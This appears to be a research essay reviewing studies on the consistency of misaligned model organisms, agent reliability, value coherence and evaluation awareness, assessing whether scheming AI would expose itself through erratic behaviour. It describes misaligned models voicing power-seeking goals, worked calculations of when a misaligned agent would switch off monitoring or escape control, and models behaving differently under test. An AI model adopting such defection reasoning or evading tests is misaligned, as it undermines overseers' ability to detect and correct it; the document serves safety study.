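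A version of GPT-4.1 finetuned on insecure code had an average spread of 0.89 nats, equivalent to giving about 2.4 incompatible answers equally often on every question. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When they asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it said in one answer that it always strove for maximum power, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place and might have to break rules to do so.

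Another model was trained on answers that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" The model had apparently learned to bring up Hitler in all sorts of contexts instead of learning to be him, although other researchers had described it as adopting his persona.

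The scatter in these results probably comes from narrow finetuning more than from misalignment, so it may not support the heterogeneity safeguard, which relies on misaligned models contradicting themselves often enough to be easy to catch. Models finetuned on economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant also became less consistent, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their consistency. Adding written reasoning to the training data of three misaligned models reduced their spread by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, though they remained much less consistent than standard models. Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials of each remedy and don't regard the matter as settled.

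Loss of ability explains at most part of the pattern, because the Hitler model contradicted itself even though its score on a test of school mathematics did not fall. On the same test, the model trained on insecure code scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1, and one trained to exploit scoring rules scored 20 points lower.

A model that became misaligned during ordinary training, on a vast range of data, might therefore behave as consistently as today's standard models. The erratic behaviour of model organisms isn't good evidence that such a model would reveal its misalignment. This behaviour also makes model organisms poor substitutes for the patient deceiver that Hubinger described, because a model that can't describe itself consistently can hardly follow a long-term plan.

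### Scatter or a response to the prompt

Repeated answers to one unchanging prompt reveal only scatter. To compare it with context-driven variation, Graham and colleagues asked 20 further questions, most of them factual, in three ways each. One version was neutral, and the other two added a cue that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, they asked whether it is illegal to drive barefoot in the United States, with no cue, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. They took 20 answers to each version and had the judge sort all 60 together. The total spread then splits into two parts:

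total spread = spread within framings + spread between framings

The spread within framings is the entropy of the 20 answers to one version, averaged over the three versions. The spread between framings is the rest of the total spread. Suppose a model says that barefoot driving is legal in all 20 answers to the neutral version and all 20 to the version with a tip, but illegal in all 20 to the version with a threat. The total spread is 0.64 nats, all of it between framings. If the model instead says "legal" ten times and "illegal" ten times in every version, the total is 0.69 nats, all of it within framings.

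The standard models hardly varied. Each gave compatible answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. The models trained on insecure code and on exploiting scoring rules contradicted themselves on every question, with average spreads of 0.54 and 0.64 nats. Wherever a model had much spread, the part within framings was several times larger than the part between them, so these models were mostly inconsistent under the same framing, and the cues added little.

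Variation within framings is the kind that could produce independent slips. But most of these questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, have well-known answers, and a tip gives a model little reason to change them. Only one question, whether the model would quietly gain computing power or influence, involved something a misaligned model might want. The added cues for that question were that the conversation was a safety evaluation or that it was off the record.

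## Whether stronger agents are steadier on long and varied tasks

Most of the models that Graham and colleagues tested gave a short answer to each question. An AI agent that books flights or searches the web makes many choices in a row, and an early choice can change all the later ones. Agents that run on newer models succeed at far more tasks than older ones, but repeated attempts at the same task still often end differently. How much steadier agents have become depends a lot on the measure used.

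In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

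Every agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked its most probable token. Runs can still differ because servers round their calculations differently depending on how busy they are, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. On GAIA, the web pages may also have changed between runs, so some of the variation may not be random.

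Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which think in writing before they act, so these models ran at their default settings. They are more common among the newer models, so the newer models may look less consistent, compared with the older ones, than they really are.

### Passing the same task twice

For each task, let p be the share of attempts that succeed. The task's score is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

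and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Outcome consistency | Chance that two attempts end differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that fails every time it tries to rebook a cancelled flight gets a perfect consistency score on that task. If an upgrade lets it succeed three times in ten, it has become more capable, but its score falls to 0.16. The score returns to 0.64 only when the agent succeeds nine times in ten. A model's consistency can therefore fall and then rise as it learns a task, and a benchmark full of tasks it has only partly learned will make a strong model look erratic.

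Consistency scores can be misleading. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, the weakest agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The weakest agent was consistent largely because it nearly always failed.

One can partly correct for this by calculating what each agent would score if it had the same chance of passing every question. With five attempts per question, even an agent with a 50% chance would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five results can't split evenly and are often lopsided by chance. The weakest agent, with a 12.9% chance, would score about 0.64, and Gemini 3.5 Flash would score 0.47. Both agents score higher than these figures, so each reliably passes some questions and fails others, but Gemini exceeds its figure by more. Rabanser and colleagues describe their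 measures as independent of accuracy, but this one isn't entirely independent.

Older accounts of the study give much lower scores because the formula in an early draft mistakenly gave zero to every task unless all five attempts ended the same way. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction. It also describes three ways agents could get GAIA's answers during the test, including from copies on public websites, which the team has since blocked.

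### Steadier results by more varied routes

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps agents took, because agents can reach the same result in different ways. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, calculates and answers. On its next attempt, it searches, calculates, opens the file and answers. Both attempts use each type of action equally often, so the agent scores 1 for consistency of action types. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four steps, so it scores 0.5 for consistency of order.

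Another measure, resource consistency, covers how much the agent's use of resources, such as money and time, varies between runs. If that use typically varies by 30% of its average, the score is about 0.74.

The robustness scores compare an agent's accuracy after some change in conditions with its ordinary accuracy. An agent that normally passes 80% of tasks and passes 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75. Princeton University's *Provider: Google* page gives these scores for an older and a newer version of Gemini Pro:

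| | GAIA, 2.5 Pro | GAIA, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench, 2.5 Pro | τ-bench, 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Consistency of order | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Resource consistency | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

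The newer version reached the same outcome more often on both benchmarks, but on GAIA its actions varied more from run to run. This fits the earlier point that on long tasks an agent may reliably get the required result without taking the same steps each time.

OpenAI's models improved less in consistency on GAIA. Outcome consistency rose from 0.58 for GPT-5.2 to 0.60 for GPT-5.5, while accuracy rose from 33.2% to 62.8%. After adjusting for the small number of attempts, a score of 0.60 means two attempts at the same question end differently about a quarter of the time.

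Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more. That is plausible, but small models also fail more often, and a model that fails consistently gets a high consistency score. This may be why their result seems to conflict with Graham and colleagues' finding that larger models repeat their answers more often on a fixed set of multiple-choice questions.

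On harder GAIA questions, some agents' outcomes varied more from run to run, while other agents failed consistently. Costs became less predictable for most agents as difficulty increased. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on hard questions, which gives two runs more chances to diverge.

Most agents coped well when a fifth of their tool calls failed, or when a database's date format changed. Rewording the instructions was more damaging. On GAIA, scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the newest models generally did modestly better than older ones. But these scores compare only averages, so an agent that passed only the first half of the tasks with the original wording and only the second half with the new wording would score a perfect 1, even though every result had changed.

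### How slow the progress is

The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success. It ranged from 0.69 for the weakest agent, which had 16.7% accuracy, to 0.87 for the best, which had 74.6%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

Part of that slowness arises because the weakest agent already scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.80 for outcome consistency, which left both scores little room to rise. The Gemini results suggest that some agents have become noticeably steadier on tasks they used to pass only sometimes. The evidence for a general stall is weaker than the headline suggests, though GPT-5.5's results on GAIA show that accuracy can rise a lot while outcome consistency barely changes.

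In *New Paper*, a blog post about the early draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. If the trend continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable within about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think unattended, high-stakes work needs at least 99.9% accuracy. At 99.9%, an agent doing a thousand independent tasks still has about a 63% chance of failing at least one.

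The dashboard has no results for models newer than those in the paper. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are considerably weaker than the best models of autumn 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and these newer models may well be steadier.

### Knowing which attempts will fail

A misaligned agent that could tell exactly when it would succeed would never defect too soon. Rabanser and colleagues' tests of predictability therefore bear more directly on premature defection than their tests of consistency do. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

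They scored the answers in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent that gives 80% for every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed.

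Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it succeeds overall, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, discrimination on GAIA fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5, while calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79. The newer model's remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

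Whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident also matters. On τ-bench, all the agents were badly overconfident, which would make a scheming agent more likely to act early. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. A scheming agent with that tendency would pass up opportunities that would have worked, and people would have less to notice.

These results apply only loosely to a plot. The agents judged ordinary tasks after finishing them, whereas a plotter has to judge its chances beforehand, with little relevant practice, and might do so considerably worse.

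### Half the time and four times in five

GAIA and τ-bench provide little evidence about work that lasts for hours. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gives agents tasks of very different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. It estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

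On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR later reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The 50% horizon was almost eleven times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 and at least five times for Mythos Preview.

If an agent completed every task shorter than four hours and failed every longer one, its two horizons would be the same. A narrower gap therefore means that an agent's success depends more sharply on task length. A wide gap can come from scatter, where the agent passes the same half-hour task on some attempts and fails it on others, or from jaggedness, where it always passes some half-hour tasks and always fails others. The two horizons aren't enough to distinguish scatter from jaggedness.

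A simple model helps to show how wide the gap is. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute of a task, whatever the task. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of fixed length, and its 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1

Under that assumption, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes instead of 27. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for the agent. It fails some short tasks that look easy and completes some long ones, which widens the gap between the two horizons.

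Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least sixteen hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. The figures therefore don't establish that the gap halved between the two models. If the true horizon were about 33 hours, the ratio would be the same for both.

The two sets of tasks also differ. METR revised its set in January 2026, and Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes on the revised set. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't settle the matter, because METR doesn't regard them as robust.

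The growth of the 80% horizon is better evidence that agents have become steadier. It rose nearly sevenfold, which is probably too much for the changes to the test to explain. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also widened in absolute terms, from about four and a half hours for Opus 4.5 to at least thirteen for Mythos Preview. Agents succeed on tasks in this range more than 50% but less than 80% of the time. If people give each new agent the longest tasks it can usually complete, they may see about as many failures as before.

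### One model, two scores

An agent's abilities can also depend on the software around the model, often called a harness, which gives the model its instructions and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

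ARC Prize treats the lower, standard score as the fair comparison with other models, but the difference between the two scores is more informative about jaggedness than either score alone. Changing the software that manages Astra's context, without changing its weights, removes much of the serious weakness in exploring new situations that the standard score suggests.

Two instances of the same model may have very different abilities if their employers use different harnesses. A bank's agent might forget what it learned an hour ago, while an insurer's agent keeps good notes. If both were misaligned and judged their own abilities to be the same, the bank's agent would be more likely to overestimate its chances of misbehaving undetected and get caught. A safety test with a poor harness could also miss some of the insurer's agent's abilities.

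Consistency also still varies by kind of task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on GAIA but 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent works in a closed system with a limited set of tools and replies from a customer, whereas the open web used in GAIA offers many more ways to go wrong. Escaping a developer's control looks more like a task on the open web, so an agent that seems dependable in routine office work could still be erratic when trying to escape.

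### Misjudged attempts and uneven aims

Suppose a misaligned model can switch off its monitoring in 80% of the situations it meets. It knows this average but can't tell the good opportunities from the bad ones. If it acts whenever it estimates at least a 75% chance of success, it will act every time. Over five independent attempts, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one succeeds and a 67% chance that at least one fails. Uneven ability makes early exposure more likely, but it also lets some attempts succeed, and people may learn about a failed attempt too late.

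If the model's discrimination improved enough for it to recognise the fifth of its opportunities where it would fail, it would skip them and never get caught, even though it had become no better at switching off monitors. The weak discrimination on GAIA is therefore some evidence for the heterogeneity safeguard, and probably more relevant than the variation in how agents order their searches. That evidence would quickly weaken if developers learned to train agents to recognise their own failures, which customers badly want.

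These results don't show that an agent's aims vary. Each benchmark task has the same goal on every attempt. An agent that books the wrong flight in two of five attempts may have been trying to book the right one every time. Rabanser and colleagues did check whether agents broke the airline's rules, for example by skipping identity checks. Claude 3 Haiku, an early model, broke at least one rule in about 64% of tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%.

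That is a large improvement in conduct, but the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and newer models may make that mistake less often only because they are better at arithmetic. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. To find out whether a model's aims change, researchers have to offer it choices that are equally easy to carry out but serve different ends.

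## Whether stronger models keep the same values from one context to the next

When researchers make language models choose between two outcomes at a time, stronger models' choices fit a single ranking better than weaker models' do. This is the main evidence that values become more coherent as capability grows. But the ranking depends partly on how researchers ask and on what job the model is doing. In one careful test, promising models an outcome they ranked highly did not make them work better.

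### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how likely each model was to choose one over the other.

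They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, because a model may judge the same outcome differently on different occasions. The chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below the number in brackets. Suppose a model gives a carbon tax an average utility of 1.5 with a spread of 0.6, and a kayak 0.5 with a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 1 and the combined spread is also 1, so the model should choose the tax about 84% of the time. If both spreads doubled, the figure would fall to about 69%. No set of scores fits circular preferences well.

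Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately, and circular preferences were rarer. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random.

More capable models also treated uncertain outcomes more consistently. For example, the utility a model assigns to a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility it assigns to the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap between the two shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68. The pattern partly extended to answers in the models' own words. On questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted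 utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) replicates the link between capability and coherence with new sets of questions, so the link probably doesn't depend on one particular list of questions. It also fits the money-pump argument.

But greater competence could produce much of the same pattern. A model that doesn't understand the effects of a rise in interest rates can't rank it sensibly against anything else. As it learns more about the world, its answers may fit a single ranking better even if its values stay the same. The absence of circular preferences is also weak evidence of stable values, since a model that always chose the longer description would never produce them.

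Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes, but preferences like these would matter a great deal if models acted on them.

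### When neither answer fits

On some questions, a model always answered "A", or always "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference and counted these cases as an even split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate. This happened less often in larger models, which suggests that they are indifferent less often.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions whether surveys of models' values measure a property of the model or only the survey's design. GPT-4o preferred a neutral option when it was given one, so its apparent ranking of nationalities may have come from being forced to choose.

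The neutral answer isn't necessarily more revealing than the forced one, because GPT-4o may have learned in training that neutrality is the acceptable reply to such questions. Some real decisions also don't allow a neutral choice. An agent that has to send ten ambulances to twelve emergencies must leave somebody waiting, and a slight preference that it never expresses in conversation could determine who waits. GPT-4o's answers alone can't show whether stronger models are indifferent more or less often than weaker ones.

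Models can also be inconsistent when asked for numbers instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether each of six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question fit a single set of dollar values, and rejects this for all six. Changing how the question was asked sometimes reversed which of two offers a model preferred. Six models are too few to show whether more capable models are more consistent.

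### Improving one of the options

A ranking can match all of a model's choices among a fixed list of options and still fail to predict its choice when an option changes slightly. A model that would rather see a modest pollution treaty than receive a kayak should also choose a much stronger treaty over the kayak.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, and used GPT-5.5 to check that all seven versions, including the original, were in the right order. A hundred sets passed the checks. Each model being tested then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair.

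A set passes a comparison if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For example, the set fails if the model chooses the original treaty over the kayak 50% of the time but a slightly stronger treaty over the kayak only 45% of the time. The table shows the share of comparisons that passed for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning.

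| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

No model came close to the 100% that Ajayi and colleagues would expect from fully coherent values. The models could generally identify the better of two versions of the same outcome. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the better version in 99% of direct comparisons, even without reasoning.

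More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, but they also point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

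The scores are only a rough guide to which model is most coherent, because a model can pass by ignoring the differences between versions. For example, a model that prefers the kayak to every treaty chooses the treaty 0% of the time and passes. This is probably part of the reason Opus 4.6 scored so high. With reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions, the lowest share of any model tested. Opus 4.6 also wrote the versions, which may have helped it.

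GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. It passed only a quarter of the time, but 86% of its comparisons showed a reliable trend. Many of its failures were therefore dips in a generally rising line. Losing one more choice out of twenty is enough to cause a dip, and some neighbouring versions may also have been too similar for a model to tell apart.

Ajayi and colleagues found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on protecting life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. Their explanation is plausible, but the test included only one set of versions about religion and three about personal freedom.

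The experiment is good evidence that a ranking fitted to one list doesn't fully hold for similar cases. It is weaker evidence against a link between capability and consistency, because the measure rewards insensitivity and GPT-5.4 is the only model family tested at several sizes.

### The same choice in a different job

People using a model rarely ask it which state of the world it would prefer. It makes choices while doing other tasks, such as writing an article. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions and after long passages of code. But none of these changes gave the models a different purpose for their choices.

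In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the purpose of the models' choices. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models chose either with no particular task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly in writing before each choice.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, such as which has cooler people and which is more democratic. Trhlik and colleagues counted only choices that stayed the same when the options swapped places, to rule out effects of option order. For each quality and each pair of settings, they tested whether the choices differed by more than chance would explain, and found that they did in 37% of the tests. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B alone, compared with 10% when they only reworded the question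 and 5% when they only changed the temperature. Up to about 5% of such tests would find a difference by chance when none exists, so changing the temperature may have had no effect.

In the other experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted Thurstonian utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, including saved lives, money and the model's own shutdown. The broad order changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average across the models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

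The trade-offs between outcomes, measured by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, changed more. For a typical pair, the highest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

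| Model | Country tests with a significant change | Outcome ranks with a significant change | Average change in rank | Typical change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 12% | 2.7 places | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 17% | 1.5 places | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 29% | 3.0 places | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 18% | 2.9 places | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 33% | 2.6 places | 3.68 times |

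Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context increases with capability, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of statistically significant changes and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest. But on average, outcomes moved about as far in rank in Llama as in Claude. Claude's choices may vary less at random, which would make a shift of the same size easier to distinguish from chance. If so, the stronger model's ranking depends more predictably on the task but doesn't move further.

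Exchange rates changed most in Claude, but they can exaggerate how much a model's values change. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its exchange rate against every other outcome doubles, although its rank may barely change. Five models from four developers are too few to show whether capability makes values more sensitive to the task, but there is no sign in the data that it makes them less sensitive.

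Models can make different choices without having different values, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' preferences shifted or only their guesses about what the user expected. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether all of a model's instances share an aim, though it may not matter to someone who relies on the model's choices.

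### Years, audiences and languages

Smaller cues can also change a model's judgements. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked 13 models which of three descriptions, one of them a stereotype, most people would consider typical. They kept the descriptions the same but varied the year, country, style of conversation or implied observer in the prompt.

DeepSeek v3.2 chose the stereotype 13 percentage points more often when the observer was dissimilar rather than similar, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Setting the question in 1990 rather than 2030 significantly increased stereotyped answers in four of the six models that Basu and Chakraborty tested most thoroughly, by up to nine points. Some of this change may be accurate, because the question was about what most people think, which changes over time.

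They also tested models on a few realistic decisions. When GPT-3.5 had to choose among three similarly qualified job applicants, it picked the one with diversity leadership experience 20% of the time when the prompt was set in 2024 and 2% of the time when it was set in 1985. The results don't show a trend with capability. Different models responded to different cues, so a model that was consistent across audiences might not be consistent across years.

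In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government limits people's rights, each in eight languages. They scored the answers from 1 for strong rejection to 5 for strong endorsement. Most models endorsed the limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

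The answers also changed when a model wrote a paragraph instead of giving a number, and when the prompt told it to act as a defender of individual rights or of government authority. Samway and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues, who similarly found that trivial format changes can alter a model's answers more than real differences between cultures do.

This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's rankings are similar in different languages. If a model's support for every restriction rose by one point in Hindi, its ranking of them would stay the same. A high correlation between rankings can therefore hide a shift that matters to the people affected.

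Even if larger models endorse more restrictions on average, they may not give the same answers in every language. A model could average 2 by scoring 2 in every language, or by scoring 1 in half of them and 3 in the rest. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the models, varied most between languages, which hints that weaker models are less consistent. But the models also differ in their developers and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

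### Working for a preferred outcome

In most of these experiments, the model only has to state a choice or a judgement. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it performs. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by the usual standard these models had coherent preferences.

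The models then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, such as saving a thousand people of a certain nationality from terminal illness. In the other, it came from the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing which outcomes the prompts had offered.

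The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the seven models did reliably better work for the preferred outcome on any of the four tasks. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

Other reasons given in the prompt could improve the models' work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, with reliable gains in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, though less. When the prompt said a sponsor would fund something harmful if the work won, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from a prompt that mentioned no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject,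 so an aversion from training seems to have affected the work while the models' own rankings did not.

This is strong evidence that a coherent ranking need not act as an incentive, but preferences could affect conduct in other ways. A lawyer who prefers one charity to another may not write better briefs when a win would benefit that charity, but may still leave it money in a will. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites other recent work in which models' behaviour often differed significantly from the values they claimed to hold.

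Zhou and Ackerman report no trend with capability. Their fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of choices for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus, but neither model reliably worked better for outcomes it preferred. They did not test the strongest models available because of the cost, so a link between preferences and effort could still appear in much stronger models.

### From answers to actions

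Coherent answers to one questionnaire are good evidence that a model will rank the same outcomes similarly if it takes the questionnaire again. They are weak evidence that it will make the same trade-offs in a different task, and even weaker evidence that its ranking explains its behavior. Greater capability clearly improves coherence on a fixed list of outcomes, but nobody has shown that it makes values more stable across tasks.

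If instances did act on trade-offs that change with their task, some would be more willing than others to take risks. The misaligned model in the hundred offices, which valued a theft at 1 and getting caught at −9, needed a chance of success above 90%. Suppose a different job raised the value of the theft to 2.47, matching the typical change in exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues found. An instance doing that job would act at a lower chance of success:

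9 / (9 + 2.47) ≈ 78%

All the instances might give identical answers to a questionnaire presented without a task, yet those in the riskier job would be more likely to act too soon. That could expose the model early, but less reliably than independent slips would, because every instance in the same job would have the same lower threshold for acting. Running a thousand more of them would add little variety, and if no instance were doing that job, the difference would never appear.

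## Whether stronger models act differently when they think they are tested

A developer who learns that a model takes more risks in one kind of job can test it in that job. Testing helps much less if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Newer models recognise tests more often than older ones. Recognising a test also affects how they behave, though most experiments have found modest effects. In one comparison, the models behaved worse in the test than in real use.

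### Asking, reading and probing

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The researchers scored each record by the share of answers that called it a test, then calculated AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that separates the two perfectly.

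The answers depend a lot on the question. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The choice of real conversations also affects the answers. In one experiment, all six models judged sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Asking may also prompt a model to consider that it is being tested, and a model that is hiding something could lie.

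Researchers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. This catches models that mention the possibility unprompted, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* cites research in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic, and also warns that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

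Researchers can use a probe to look for signs inside a model that it recognizes a test. They record the model's internal activity while it reads test-like prompts and ordinary ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference defines a direction, and a new prompt scores higher the further its activity lies along that direction. This method doesn't require the model to say anything, but the probe may detect an exam-like format instead of a test, and the model may not use the information. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that a probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in the smallest Llama 3.2 model. When asked directly, the same model was right in only 51% of its readable answers.

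### Size matters less than training

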